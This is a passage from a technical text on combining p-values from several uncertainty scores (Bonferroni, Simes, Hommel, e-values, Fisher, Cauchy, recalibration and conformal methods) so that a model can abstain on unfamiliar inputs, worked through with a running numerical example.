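The bound holds under any dependence between the p-values. It is nearly exact if the events rarely occur together and loose if they often do. At a level of 5%, the rule rejects 4.9% of ordinary cases when three p-values are independent, but only 1.7% when they are identical.

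The same proof works with unequal weights $w_k$, as long as they add up to 1 and the developer chooses them before seeing the p-values. The system can then abstain when any $p_k$ is at most $w_k\alpha$. With half the weight on distance, that score's threshold would be 2.5%, and the system would decline the tenancy question.

A rule by Rüger uses the $k$-th smallest p-value, $p_{(k)}$, for a $k$ fixed in advance:

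$$F_k=\frac{K}{k}\,p_{(k)}.$$

Under the null hypothesis, the expected number of p-values at or below $k\alpha/K$ is at most $k\alpha$. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity with mean $m$ reaches $c$ with probability at most $m/c$, so the probability that $k$ or more p-values fall at or below this threshold is at most $\alpha$. Bonferroni is the case $k=1$. With three scores and $k=2$, the merged p-value for the tenancy question is 0.09.

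The Simes rule avoids choosing $k$ by taking the smallest of these values:

$$F_{\text{Simes}}=\min_{k=1,\dots,K}\frac{K}{k}\,p_{(k)}.$$

If the p-values are independent and uniform, the Simes test rejects with probability exactly $\alpha$. It is also valid under positive regression dependence, which roughly means that a higher value of one p-value makes higher values of the others more likely, but it can fail under other kinds of dependence. For example, with two scores and a level of 5%, the test rejects if the smaller p-value is at most 2.5% or the larger is at most 5%. Suppose that whenever one p-value is at most 2.5%, the other is above 5%, and that whenever one is between 2.5% and 5%, so is the other. The test then rejects when the first p-value is at most 2.5%, when the second is at most 2.5%, or when both are between 2.5% and 5%. Each of these cases has probability 2.5% and they never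 overlap, so the false-rejection rate is 7.5%.

Hommel's rule restores validity under any dependence by multiplying the Simes value by

$$\ell_K=1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1K.$$

The factor is 1.5 for two scores, equal to the excess in the example, and 1.83 for three. Benjamini and Yekutieli use the same factor to control the false discovery rate under arbitrary dependence.

It is unclear whether uncertainty scores need this correction, because nobody has shown that positive regression dependence holds for a given set of scores. Long questions might, for instance, have low perplexity per token but lie far from the average embedding, which would make two of the scores move in opposite directions. Magesh and colleagues write that the property does not hold for their p-values because these are highly dependent through the common input. But a shared input does not rule it out, since identical p-values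 satisfy the property and are as dependent as possible.

### E-values

E-values give a general way to prove that a rule is valid under any dependence. Ramdas and Wang (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, define an e-value as a nonnegative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 under the null hypothesis. Large e-values are evidence against the null. By Markov's inequality, an e-value reaches $1/\alpha$ with probability at most $\alpha$ under the null, so a system that abstains when the e-value is at least 20 abstains on at most 5% of ordinary cases.

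E-values are easy to merge because the expected value of an average is the average of the expected values, however the quantities depend on each other. The average of several e-values is therefore another e-value. To use this with p-values, the developer needs a calibrator, a decreasing function $f$ for which

$$\int_0^1 f(p)\,dp\le 1\quad\text{and}\quad f(p)=0\ \text{for }p>1.$$

A calibrator, which is unrelated to the calibration set, turns any valid p-value into an e-value. For example, $f(p)=1/(2\sqrt p)$ gives e-values of 3.54, 2.04 and 0.91 for the tenancy question. Their average is 2.16, and its reciprocal, 0.46, is a valid merged p-value.

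This is a weak result for three p-values of which two are fairly small. The method wastes power because one calibrator has to serve every level at once. It is better to fix $\alpha$ and rescale the calibrator to it. If $f$ is a calibrator, $f(p/\alpha)/\alpha$ also has an expected value of at most 1, so the system may abstain when

$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}f\!\left(\frac{p_k}{\alpha}\right)\ge 1.$$

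The merged p-value is the smallest $\alpha$ at which this holds.

Hommel's rule follows from a calibrator that is a step function. Let $f$ equal $K/j$ on the $j$-th of $K$ steps, each $1/(K\ell_K)$ wide, and zero beyond them. Its integral is $\frac{1}{\ell_K}\left(1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1K\right)=1$, as required. If Hommel's rule rejects, then for some $m$, at least $m$ p-values are at most $m\alpha/(K\ell_K)$. Each contributes at least $K/m$ to the sum, so the sum is at least $K$ and the average is at least 1.

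### Arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means

The average of several p-values is generally not a p-value. Vovk and Wang (2018), in *Combining p-values via averaging*, credit Rüschendorf with showing that twice the average is one:

$$F_{\text{arith}}=\frac{2}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k.$$

Ramdas and Wang give a short proof with the calibrator $f(p)=2-2p$ for $p$ up to 1 and zero above. Its integral is 1. If twice the average is at most $\alpha$, then

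$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K\left(2-\frac{2p_k}{\alpha}\right)\ge 1.$$

Replacing any negative terms with zero can only increase the left side, so the rule above also rejects, and the probability that it does so is at most $\alpha$.

An example with two scores shows why the average must be multiplied by at least 2. Suppose their p-values are below 5% on the same 5% of ordinary questions, but in opposite order, so that on these questions one is $0.05\,U$ and the other is $0.05\,(1-U)$ for a uniform random number $U$. Each is a valid p-value. Their average is 2.5% on all of these questions, so it is at or below 2.5% on 5% of ordinary questions, twice as often as a valid p-value may be.

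The geometric mean needs the factor $e\approx 2.72$:

$$F_{\text{geo}}=e\,(p_1p_2\cdots p_K)^{1/K}.$$

Here the calibrator is $-\ln p$, which also has an integral of 1. The average of $-\ln(p_k/\alpha)$ is at least 1 exactly when the geometric mean is at most $\alpha/e$. The best possible factor is slightly lower than $e$ when there are few p-values. Vovk and Wang's figures imply 2.00 for two and 2.52 for three, and for five or more the factor is less than 1% below $e$.

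The harmonic mean, $K/(1/p_1+\dots+1/p_K)$, depends mostly on the smallest p-values. The function $1/p$ has an infinite integral near zero, so no single constant works for every $K$. A factor of $e\ln K$ is enough for $K>2$, and the smallest valid factor is

$$a_K=\frac{(y+K)^2}{(y+1)K},\qquad\text{where } y>0 \text{ solves } y^2=K\big((y+1)\ln(y+1)-y\big).$$

Vovk and Wang list $a_3$ as 2.499, but solving the equation gives 2.746. The listed number is $a_3/\ln 3$, and using it as the factor would make the test reject too often in the worst case, so it is safer to solve the equation than to copy the printed values.

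### Fisher's rule and its failure for correlated scores

Fisher's rule adds up the logarithms of the p-values:

$$T=-2\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ln p_k.$$

If $p_k$ is uniform, $-2\ln p_k$ has a chi-squared distribution with 2 degrees of freedom. The sum of $K$ independent ones has $2K$ degrees of freedom, and the merged p-value is the probability that such a variable is at least $T$. With $q$ for the product of the p-values and $L=-\ln q$, this is

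$$F_{\text{Fisher}}=q\sum_{j=0}^{K-1}\frac{L^j}{j!}.$$

The three p-values for the tenancy question multiply to 0.00036, which gives a merged p-value of 0.0145 under Fisher's rule. The rule counts the 0.06 as independent evidence in addition to the 0.02.

If the scores are copies of each other, the extra copies add no evidence. Fisher's rule rejects when the geometric mean of the p-values falls below a cutoff. The geometric mean of identical p-values is their common value, so the false-rejection rate equals the cutoff. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Trade-off between validity and efficiency of merging p-values under arbitrary dependence*, give the cutoff for $K$ p-values as $\exp(-\chi^2/2K)$, where $\chi^2$ is the upper 5% point of the chi-squared distribution with $2K$ degrees of freedom. Multiplying this cutoff by the smallest factor that makes the geometric mean a valid p-value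 under any dependence gives the false-rejection rate under the worst dependence.

| Number of scores | Independent | Identical | Worst possible dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 9.3% | 18.7% |
| 3 | 5% | 12.3% | 31.0% |
| 11 | 5% | 21.4% | 58.2% |

These are false-rejection rates of a nominal 5% test with a large calibration set. With identical scores, the rate approaches $1/e$, or about 37%, as the number of scores grows. Uncertainty scores are rarely identical, but distances measured at neighbouring layers of a network may be nearly identical, and adding more of them raises the rate.

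Brown's method, published in 1975, corrects Fisher's rule for correlation. It keeps the statistic $T$ but replaces its reference distribution by a scaled chi-squared distribution with the right mean and variance. The mean is always $2K$. If the logarithms of the p-values have an average pairwise correlation of $\rho$, the variance is $4K\big(1+(K-1)\rho\big)$, and matching both gives

$$\frac{T}{c}\sim\chi^2_{2K/c},\qquad c=1+(K-1)\rho.$$

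When $\rho=0$, this is Fisher's rule. When the p-values are identical, $\rho=1$ and the method correctly returns their common value. For values of $\rho$ in between, the method is approximate, because the mean and variance of $T$ do not determine how often $T$ is very large. The approximation can be good. If two scores are identical on a random half of questions and independent on the rest, a nominal 5% test rejects about 4.7% of ordinary cases. The developer can estimate $\rho$ from the calibration questions, but the outcome may depend on the estimate. For the tenancy question, the merged p-value is 0.047 with $\rho=0.5$ and 0.053 with $\rho=0.6$. Vovk and Wang set aside extensions of Fisher's method to dependent p-values because the results are only approximately valid.

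### The Cauchy combination

The Cauchy combination is less sensitive to correlation. It transforms each p-value into a number that has a standard Cauchy distribution under the null hypothesis, averages these, and transforms the average back:

$$C=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\tan\!\Big(\pi\big(\tfrac12-p_k\big)\Big),\qquad F_{\text{Cauchy}}=\frac12-\frac{\arctan C}{\pi}.$$

The Cauchy distribution has such heavy tails that averaging independent copies does not narrow it. The average of $K$ independent standard Cauchy variables is again standard Cauchy, and the average of $K$ identical ones is too. The rule therefore has exactly the nominal error rate when the scores are independent, when they are identical, and when they are identical on some random share of questions and independent on the rest. Chen and colleagues prove that this is the only rule that averages transformed p-values and has this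 property for every $K$, and that Simes is the only such rule based on ordered p-values.

Between the two extremes, the guarantee is weaker. If every pair of p-values has the dependence of two correlated Gaussian variables, the error rate approaches $\alpha$ as $\alpha$ shrinks, but this doesn't guarantee that it stays below 5% when $\alpha = 0.05$. Under arbitrary dependence, the worst-case error rate at small $\alpha$ is the same as for the uncorrected harmonic mean, which is about $2.7\alpha$ with three scores.

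The two rules also give similar results when one p-value is very small and none is close to 1. For the tenancy question, the Cauchy combination gives 0.0434 and the uncorrected harmonic mean gives 0.0429.

Conformal p-values create a further problem for the Cauchy rule because they equal exactly 1 when the new score is lower than every calibration score. The transformed value is then minus infinity, and the merged p-value is 1 whatever the other scores are. Unusually predictable wording in a question could therefore cancel an extreme distance from the training data. Values slightly below 1 have a similar effect, since 0.999 exactly offsets 0.001.

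### The tenancy question under each rule

| Rule | Dependence allowed | Merged p-value | Decision at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher | Independence | 0.0145 | Abstain |
| Cauchy | Independent or identical; approximate for Gaussian dependence | 0.043 | Abstain |
| Brown, $\rho=0.5$ | Approximate | 0.047 | Abstain |
| Simes | Independence or positive regression dependence | 0.06 | Answer |
| Bonferroni | Any | 0.06 | Answer |
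| Hommel | Any | 0.11 | Answer |
| Harmonic mean × 2.746 | Any | 0.12 | Answer |
| Geometric mean × $e$ | Any | 0.19 | Answer |
| Arithmetic mean × 2 | Any | 0.25 | Answer |
| Average e-value, $f(p)=1/(2\sqrt p)$ | Any | 0.46 | Answer |

The merged values differ by a factor of 32, although every rule starts from the same three p-values. Fisher's rule and the geometric mean both use the product of the p-values. Fisher's rule gives 0.0145 and the geometric mean gives 0.19 only because Fisher's rule assumes independence and the geometric mean does not.

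A theorem of Vovk and colleagues explains the split in the table. They call a rule symmetric if it treats all the p-values alike, and they prove that no symmetric rule that is valid under every form of dependence can give a smaller value than Simes. The Simes value for the tenancy question is 0.06, so a developer who wants the system to abstain at the 5% level must assume something about the dependence, favour some scores in advance, or add randomness to the decision.

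The arithmetic mean does poorly because the unremarkable 0.30 raises it. Bonferroni ignores that value, which suits abstention because one very small p-value may be reason enough to abstain. A large p-value can also be weak evidence that a question is familiar, as with the perplexity scores on news articles.

### Which rules can be improved?

A merging rule that is valid under any dependence among the p-values is admissible if no other such rule gives a merged value that is never larger and sometimes smaller. Using an inadmissible rule reduces detection power without strengthening the validity guarantee.

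Bonferroni is admissible, but twice the arithmetic mean is not. The proof that twice the mean is valid replaces negative terms with zero, and keeping that replacement in the rule itself gives a valid rule that is at least as good. At level $\alpha$, the new rule treats all p-values above $\alpha$ alike, so in a test at 5%, a p-value of 0.30 has the same effect as one of 0.10. For the tenancy question, this lowers the merged value from 0.25 to 0.16, and the same change to the geometric mean rule lowers its value from 0.19 to about 0.155. Both are still well above Bonferroni's 0.06.

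Vovk and colleagues prove that every admissible rule whose merged value scales in proportion to the p-values has the form of a weighted average of rescaled calibrators, so the method based on e-values can produce all of them. Some calibrators also lead to inadmissible rules, which another rule can improve.

With four or more scores, Hommel's rule is inadmissible too. Vovk and colleagues improve it by applying its staircase calibrator directly. The condition for rejection becomes

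$$\sum_{k:\;p_k\le\alpha/\ell_K}\frac{1}{\lceil K\ell_K\,p_k/\alpha\rceil}\ge 1,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. Hommel's rule needs $m$ p-values that each contribute at least $1/m$ to this sum, while the improved version accepts any mixture of contributions that reaches 1.

With only two scores, Bonferroni is the only symmetric rule that no other rule can improve. Hommel's rule, for example, can be improved. For two scores it gives $\min(3p_{(1)},1.5p_{(2)})$, and the weighted Bonferroni rule $\min(1.5p_1,3p_2)$ is never larger and is smaller whenever $p_1$ is less than half of $p_2$. Choosing among rules that are valid under any dependence therefore often means choosing how to weight the two scores.

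### Exchangeable p-values and random rules

P-values can be exchangeable, for example when a developer randomly splits the data into training and calibration sets several times and computes one p-value from each split. Fermanian, Hebiri and Salmon (2025), in *Class conditional conformal prediction for multiple inputs by p-value aggregation*, merge p-values from several photographs of one plant, which they also treat as exchangeable. Distance, perplexity and confidence are different measurements, so there is no reason to assume their p-values are exchangeable.

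Ramdas and Wang prove that exchangeability does not help a symmetric rule: if such a rule is valid for exchangeable p-values, it is valid under any dependence. The gain comes from using the order. Instead of doubling the overall average, the developer can double the smallest of the running averages:

$$F=2\min_{m=1,\dots,K}\frac{p_1+\dots+p_m}{m}.$$

If three random splits gave p-values of 0.02, 0.06 and 0.30 in that order, the result would be 0.04, compared with 0.25 from the ordinary rule. If 0.30 came first, both rules would give 0.25.

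Any p-values become exchangeable if the system shuffles them at random before merging. The running-average rule is then valid for distance, confidence and density as well. It would decline the tenancy question if the shuffle put the 0.02 first, which happens with probability one third. Ramdas and Wang also describe rules that replace the constant factor with a random one. For the arithmetic mean, the factor becomes $2/(2-U)$, where $U$ is a uniform random number, so the factor lies between 1 and 2. All these rules have a false-rejection rate of at most $\alpha$ and can detect more than the fixed versions, but they make the decision partly random, as random tie-breaking does.

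### Eleven scores and the thresholds of Algorithm 1

The trade-off between Bonferroni and Hommel changes with the number of scores. For one of their image classifiers, Magesh and colleagues merge eleven: Mahalanobis distances at five layers of the network, five scores that measure how far the correlations between a layer's features fall outside the range seen in training, and one energy score, which they compute from the network's output. Their Algorithm 1 sorts the conformal p-values and abstains if, for at least one $i$,

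$$p_{(i)}\le\frac{\alpha\,i}{K\,\ell_K}.$$

They also divide by a factor $1+\epsilon$, omitted here, to account for the finite size of the calibration set. Without that factor, the algorithm is Hommel's rule.

With $K=11$, $\ell_K$ is about 3.02. At a level of 5%, the thresholds are as follows.

| Number of low p-values, $i$ | Algorithm 1: the $i$-th smallest must be at most | Bonferroni: the smallest must be at most |
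|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00151 | 0.00455 |
| 2 | 0.00301 | |
| 3 | 0.00452 | |
| 4 | 0.00602 | |
| 11 | 0.01656 | |

The first three thresholds of Algorithm 1 are below Bonferroni's, so if Algorithm 1 abstains because of one, two or three low p-values, Bonferroni abstains too. For Algorithm 1 to abstain when Bonferroni does not, at least four p-values must be low, for example when all eleven are 0.015. If one p-value is 0.003 and the others look ordinary, Bonferroni abstains and Algorithm 1 does not.

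Magesh and colleagues include the factor $\ell_K$ to allow for arbitrary dependence between the scores. Bonferroni allows for such dependence without the factor. Their test needs it because the test considers all eleven ordered p-values and uses whichever is most favourable. A developer who expects unfamiliar images to disturb one or two layers has little reason to prefer this test to Bonferroni, but one who expects them to raise many scores moderately may benefit from it.

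Lin (2026), in *Exact grid-free confidence-region computation from dependent p-value functions under arbitrary dependence*, uses a version of Hommel's rule that checks only a few of the ordered p-values, at ranks chosen in advance, and has a smaller correction. If the developer checks only the smallest and the fourth smallest of eleven, Lin's formula gives a factor of 1.75 instead of 3.02. The thresholds become 0.0026 for the smallest and 0.0104 for the fourth smallest, both well above those of Algorithm 1. However, the rule then has no check for the case where eight or more scores are slightly raised.

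The improved version of Hommel's rule does not have this drawback. Suppose three of the eleven p-values are 0.0058, two are 0.0118 and the rest are large. The system does not abstain under Bonferroni, because 0.0058 is above the threshold of 0.00455, and it does not abstain under Algorithm 1 either. Under the improved rule, the three smallest p-values contribute a quarter each and the next two contribute an eighth each. These add up to 1, so the system abstains. The rule's false-rejection rate is still at most 5%, on average over calibration sets, however the scores depend on each other.

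Eleven equal shares also give the five distances together five times the weight of the energy score. Vovk and Wang note that merging can be done in layers, because a validly merged p-value can be an input to another rule. The developer could first merge the five distances with Bonferroni, do the same for the five correlation scores, and then merge the two results with the energy score. The threshold for energy would rise from 0.0045 to 0.0167, and the threshold for each of the other ten scores would fall to 0.0033. Adding a sixth distance would not change the energy threshold.

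## Can any fusion rule be made valid by calibrating its output?

Merging rules that hold under any dependence must allow for the worst way the scores could move together, which is why none of them brought the tenancy question below the 5% level. A developer often does not need to be so cautious, because the system can compute every score on every calibration question and count how often several are actually high at once.

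Ignoring dependence between p-values can push the error rate well above its nominal level. Lin merged conformal p-values from repeated random splits of the same data, which made them dependent. At a nominal error rate of 5%, Fisher's rule rejected the true value about 25% of the time, and Stouffer's rule, which adds normal quantiles instead of logarithms, rejected it about 35% of the time.

### Ranking the fused score

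Recalibration treats the output of a fusion rule as one more uncertainty score. The developer fixes a function $g$ of the $K$ scores, with larger values meaning more reason to abstain. The system computes it for every calibration case and for the new case, then ranks the results:

$$V_i=g(s_{i1},\dots,s_{iK}),\qquad p=\frac{1+\#\{i: V_i\ge V_{\text{new}}\}}{n+1}.$$

This p-value is valid however the scores depend on each other. The proof adds one step to the argument for a single score.

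1. Let $Z_i=(s_{i1},\dots,s_{iK})$ be the list of all scores for case $i$. If the cases are exchangeable and the score formulas are fixed, the $n+1$ lists are exchangeable too.
2. Shuffling the lists and then applying $g$ to each gives the same result as applying $g$ first and shuffling the numbers. The numbers $V_1,\dots,V_n,V_{\text{new}}$ are therefore exchangeable.
3. The rank of $V_{\text{new}}$ is then uniform if there are no ties, so $\mathbb{P}(p\le t)\le t$. Ties only make the test more cautious, as before.

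Dependence between the scores does not affect the guarantee, because reordering the cases keeps each case's scores together. The guarantee does require $g$ to be the same for all cases. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026), which describes a software package for such tests, likewise bases the guarantee on a sample split and a fixed scoring rule.

Suppose the developer has a second set of 999 encyclopedia questions and uses the original set to convert their scores into p-values. If 39 of them have a product of p-values no larger than the tenancy question's 0.00036, the tenancy question's recalibrated p-value is (39 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.04.

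Recalibration also removes the differences between rules that put cases in the same order. Fisher's rule, Brown's method and the geometric mean all depend only on the product of the p-values, yet they gave 0.0145, 0.047 and 0.19 for this question. After recalibration, all three give 0.04. No symmetric rule that is valid under every form of dependence can go below the Simes value of 0.06, but a recalibrated rule can, because it only has to be valid for the dependence in the data.

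Calibration can also improve rules that are already valid. With three identical scores, Bonferroni has a false-rejection rate of 1.7%, and ranking the smallest p-value against the calibration set raises it to the intended 5%.

Since every fixed $g$ has the same guarantee, the developer can choose among them by detection power alone. The table compares three choices of $g$ for two independent scores, each with its threshold set to reject exactly 5% of ordinary cases.

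| The two p-values | Smallest, at most 0.025 | Product, at most 0.0087 | Average, at most 0.158 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 and 0.90 | Abstain | Answer | Answer |
| 0.09 and 0.09 | Answer | Abstain | Abstain |
| 0.15 and 0.15 | Answer | Answer | Abstain |

Taking the smallest p-value works well for inputs that disturb one score strongly, while averaging works well for inputs that disturb both a little. Correlation between the scores changes the thresholds, but the new thresholds can be read from the ranking without estimating the correlation.

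The function $g$ does not have to increase with every score. Ren and colleagues subtract the Mahalanobis distance to a broad collection of web text from the Mahalanobis distance to the training data. An article that is unusual in every respect is far from both, so the distances partly cancel, whereas an article that merely comes from a different source is far only from the training data. On input embeddings, the subtraction raised the AUROC for CNN and Daily Mail articles from 0.651 to 0.828. None of the merging rules for p-values could compute this difference, because a smaller p-value never raises their result. Ranking the difference against those of held-out articles would give it the usual guarantee.

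Recalibration requires all the scores on the same cases. If two suppliers each deliver a p-value based on a private calibration set, and the developer has no ordinary cases on which to compute both, the developer can use only the rules that are valid under arbitrary dependence.

### Rank averages are averages of p-values

A common heuristic replaces each score by its percentile among $m$ reference cases and averages the percentiles. Let $r_k$ be the share of reference cases whose $k$-th score is below that of the new case. The other $m(1-r_k)$ cases score at least as high, so the conformal p-value is

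$$p_k=\frac{1+m(1-r_k)}{m+1}=1-\frac{m}{m+1}\,r_k.$$

Taking the average over the scores gives

$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k=1-\frac{m}{m+1}\cdot\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}r_k.$$

A higher average percentile means a lower average p-value, so both averages put cases in the same order. The same holds for weighted averages whose weights sum to 1. Rank averaging is therefore already a merging rule and needs only a threshold with a known error rate.

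The average percentile is a poor guide to that threshold. For the tenancy question, the average p-value is 0.127, so the average percentile is about 87%. Only 0.9% of ordinary questions would have an average this extreme if the three scores were independent, but 12.7% would if the scores were identical. A developer who abstains above an average percentile of, say, 90% therefore doesn't know the false-rejection rate until the system has ranked the average against its values on held-out questions.

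Several fusion methods for text classifiers use ranks in more complicated ways. *To Predict or Not to Predict?* (2026) lists a hybrid score that mixes the ranks of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of relevant training data, and aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity in the case itself. A weight between 0 and 1 sets the balance. *Uncertainty-aware abstention in medical diagnosis based on medical texts* (2025) describes a version, HUQ, that uses only the rank of the aleatoric score for inputs near the training data and a combined score for the rest. A modification called HUQ-2 squares each rank and multiplies it by a function of the other score.

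Recalibration works even though these formulas are not plain averages of p-values. The rule can jump between formulas and use squared ranks, as long as the weights, the boundaries between regions and the reference cases stay the same for every case.

### The Max-Simes-Fisher procedure

Haroush and colleagues apply this principle to thousands of signals inside an image classifier. Each layer of a convolutional network has many channels, and each channel produces a grid of numbers that shows where in the image it detects a certain pattern. For a given class, the procedure combines the signals from these channels in three stages.

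1. It takes the largest number in each channel's grid and ranks it against the same channel's values for training images of that class. The p-value is two-sided, because an unfamiliar image can make a channel respond unusually strongly or unusually weakly.
2. It merges the channel p-values within each layer into a Simes statistic and ranks this against training images to get one p-value per layer.
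3. It merges the layer p-values into a Fisher statistic and ranks this against validation images of the class, which played no part in training the network or in the earlier stages.

The second ranking puts layers on a common scale, since layers with more channels could otherwise dominate the result. Haroush and colleagues compared eight combinations of rules and found that Simes worked better across channels and Fisher across layers. They suggest this is because signs of an unfamiliar image appear in only a few channels of a layer, or because the channels are strongly correlated, while the signs tend to persist from layer to layer.

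Fisher's rule assumes independence, which is clearly false for layers that feed into each other, so only the last ranking makes the result valid. Dependence can still reduce detection power. Haroush and colleagues suggest that this explains weaker results on DenseNet, where each layer passes its output to many later ones. Its layer statistics are more correlated, so the Fisher statistic varies more among ordinary images, and an unfamiliar image has to be more extreme to stand out.

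The channel and layer stages can safely use training images. The network is partly fitted to these images, so new images look somewhat unusual by comparison. But validation images look unusual in the same way, and the final ranking compares new images only with validation images.

The printed algorithm has a small error in this last step. It adds 1 to the count of validation images at or below the new image, then subtracts the resulting fraction from 1. This leaves the share of images strictly above the new image, without the added 1, so the p-value can be zero. With 800 validation images and no ties, a 5% test rejects 41 of the 801 possible ranks instead of 40, or 5.1%. The error is proportionally larger at stricter thresholds.

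More importantly, Haroush and colleagues departed from the procedure in the main benchmark by estimating all the null distributions, including the last one, from training images, to match the protocol of earlier work. They acknowledge that this voids the guarantee. For one of the networks, ResNet-34, the p-values of ordinary images were too small over the middle of their range. The detection rates remain comparable between methods because the benchmark sets each method's threshold to flag 5% of ordinary test images.

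A separate experiment followed the valid procedure, using 800 held-out images from each class of CIFAR-10 (small photographs of objects) and SVHN (house numbers) for the last ranking and 200 others to inspect the p-values. It excluded CIFAR-100, which has too few images per class. In quantile plots, the p-values closely followed a uniform distribution, as the theory predicts. The procedure detected 98.1% of unfamiliar images on average, the same as the benchmark version on the same pairs of data sets, so validity required held-out images here but did not lower the detection rate.

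### Methods without a separate final ranking

*Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests* (Bergamin, Mattei and colleagues, 2022) relies directly on the independence assumption. It uses Fisher's rule to combine two p-values from a generative model, which assigns a likelihood to each image. One p-value is based on whether the likelihood is typical of ordinary images, and the other on how sensitive the likelihood is to small changes in the model's parameters.

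The paper's own illustration shows that the two statistics can be strongly dependent. If ordinary inputs follow a standard Gaussian in $D$ dimensions and the system tests one input $x$ at a time, the statistics are $|\lVert x\rVert^2-D|/2$ and $\lVert x\rVert^2$, which both depend only on the length of $x$. When $D$ is large, a nominal 5% Fisher test then rejects about 7.0% of ordinary inputs. The excess could be larger or smaller for real models. Ranking the Fisher statistic against its values on held-out data would correct it.

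Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2021), in *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers*, come closer to recalibration. They compute p-values at each layer of a network, merge them with rules from multiple testing, and set the threshold so that the detector flags a chosen share of natural inputs. Haroush and colleagues correctly object that the merged number is not a valid p-value, because the merging ignores dependence between layers. Setting the threshold from the merged scores of natural inputs mostly corrects for this.

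The threshold rule still omits the +1 that would count the new input, and it sets the threshold on the same natural inputs used to compute the p-values. Raghuram and colleagues therefore say only that the detector accepts natural inputs with a probability close to the target. Their formula also mistakenly takes the largest threshold with an acceptable false-alarm rate, which would be infinite, instead of the smallest.

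### Using one set for both stages

Using one held-out set for both the p-values and the final ranking breaks the guarantee if done in the obvious way. A developer with few examples may still be reluctant to hold out two sets, because splitting 1,998 questions in half raises the smallest possible final p-value from 1/1,999 to 1/1,000.

Suppose the fusion rule takes the smallest of eleven p-values, and the same 99 calibration questions supply both the p-values and the final ranking. The calibration question with the highest value of some score is included in its own count, so its p-value for that score is 2/100. A new question that exceeds all 99 gets 1/100, which is lower than any calibration question's p-value, so its final p-value is 0.01. If the scores are independent, 10.5% of ordinary questions exceed all 99 on at least one score, so a test at the 1% level rejects more than ten times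 as many ordinary questions as it should. With 999 calibration questions, a 0.1% test rejects 1.1% of ordinary questions and a 5% test rejects about 5.4%.

The remedy is to rank all 100 questions together, including the new one. A new question that ranks highest on any score still gets 1/100, but so does every other question that ranks highest on a score. If eleven different questions rank highest on the eleven scores, the new one ties with ten others and its final p-value is 0.11.

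This works because the fused value now depends on the other cases only through the pool as a whole:

$$V_i=h\big(Z_i;\{Z_1,\dots,Z_n,Z_{\text{new}}\}\big),$$

where the braces mean that the order does not matter. Once the pool is known, so is the collection of fused values, and the new case is equally likely to hold any of them. Marandon, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Novelty Detection with False Discovery Rate Guarantee*, state the general condition: the score function may use the calibration and test cases if reordering them leaves it unchanged. It may also use separate training data in any way.

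Besides ranks, the condition also covers the Mahalanobis distance if a developer estimates its mean and covariance from the calibration questions and the new question together. Every question then influences the estimates in the same way, which avoids the problem of comparing training examples with new ones. However, the system would have to update the estimates for each new question, and an extreme question would pull them slightly towards itself, making it seem a little less extreme.

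*Integrative conformal p-values for powerful out-of-distribution testing with labeled outliers* (Liang, Sesia and Sun, 2022) extends the idea to trained models through a form of cross-validation. The method adds the new case to the clean data, divides everything into folds, and scores each fold with a model trained on the other folds. No clean example has to be set aside for calibration alone, and the false-rejection rate stays at or below the chosen level. However, the system must retrain the models for every new case, which may be acceptable for a small detector that runs on top of a language model, but not for the language model itself.

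### Tuning the fusion rule

Choosing weights on the final calibration set is a less visible form of reuse. Suppose a developer tries ten fusion rules, sets a 5% threshold for each from the same 999 ordinary questions, and keeps the rule that catches the most questions in a large unfamiliar set. If all ten are equally good, the developer will keep the one whose threshold happened to be lowest.

With 999 calibration questions, a rule's true false-rejection rate typically differs from 5% by about 0.7 percentage points. If the ten rules' rates vary independently, the selected rule's rate averages about 6.1%. With 99 questions, it averages above 8%. Real candidates are usually correlated, which reduces the excess over 5%, but a search over continuous weights can amount to trying many more than ten candidates.

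Liang and colleagues tested a version of this mistake in simulations with up to 100 models, some of which differed only in their random seeds. The naive method computed conformal p-values with each model and kept the model that yielded the most reported outliers in the test set. Its false-rejection rate exceeded the nominal 10%, even though each model's p-values were valid on their own.

Different kinds of reuse have the following effects on the guarantee.

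| What the developer does | Is the final p-value still valid? |
|---|---|
| Fits the scores and weights on separate data | Yes |
| Ranks calibration cases among themselves, then ranks the new case against them | No |
| Ranks calibration cases and the new case in one pool | Yes |
| Chooses weights that work well on the calibration cases | No |
| Chooses weights by a criterion that ignores the order of the pool | Yes, if the system repeats the choice for each new case |
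| Computes several p-values and reports the smallest | No |

### Learning the combination

The most powerful fusion rule $g$ is the ratio $f_1/f_0$, or any increasing function of it, where $f_1$ and $f_0$ are the joint densities of the scores among unfamiliar and ordinary cases. Marandon and colleagues prove a version of this classical result for tests on a batch of inputs. The densities are unknown, but a classifier trained to distinguish the two kinds of case can approximate their ratio. As with any score trained on separate data, a poor classifier reduces detection power but leaves the rule valid.

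The classifier's training loss also matters. Marandon and colleagues show that minimising cross-entropy, the usual loss for neural networks, pushes the score towards an increasing function of the ratio. The hinge loss, used in support vector machines, pushes it towards a function with only two values, which shows which side of a boundary a case is on but not how far it is from that boundary. Such a score is valid but gives most cases the same rank.

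Their method, AdaDetect, does not need labelled examples of unfamiliar cases. It trains a classifier to separate one part of the clean data from a mixture of the remaining clean data and the unlabelled test inputs. If a share $\gamma$ of the mixture is unfamiliar, the ratio of the two densities is

$$\frac{(1-\gamma)f_0+\gamma f_1}{f_0}=1-\gamma+\gamma\,\frac{f_1}{f_0},$$

which increases with $f_1/f_0$. Clean cases in the mixture therefore make the ratio harder to learn but do not change the order it gives. The method depends on a batch that contains enough unfamiliar inputs to learn from, so it has little to offer a system that sees one question at a time.

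AdaDetect can also tune its classifier. It pools the calibration cases and the test inputs into a practice test batch and keeps the settings that give the most detections there. The guarantee still holds because this tuning treats the calibration cases and the test inputs alike, which the naive analyst did not do when maximising detections. *AutoMS* similarly looks for the detector that finds the most outliers, and it uses a jackknife, which leaves out one example at a time, to control the false discovery rate.

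### Integrative conformal p-values

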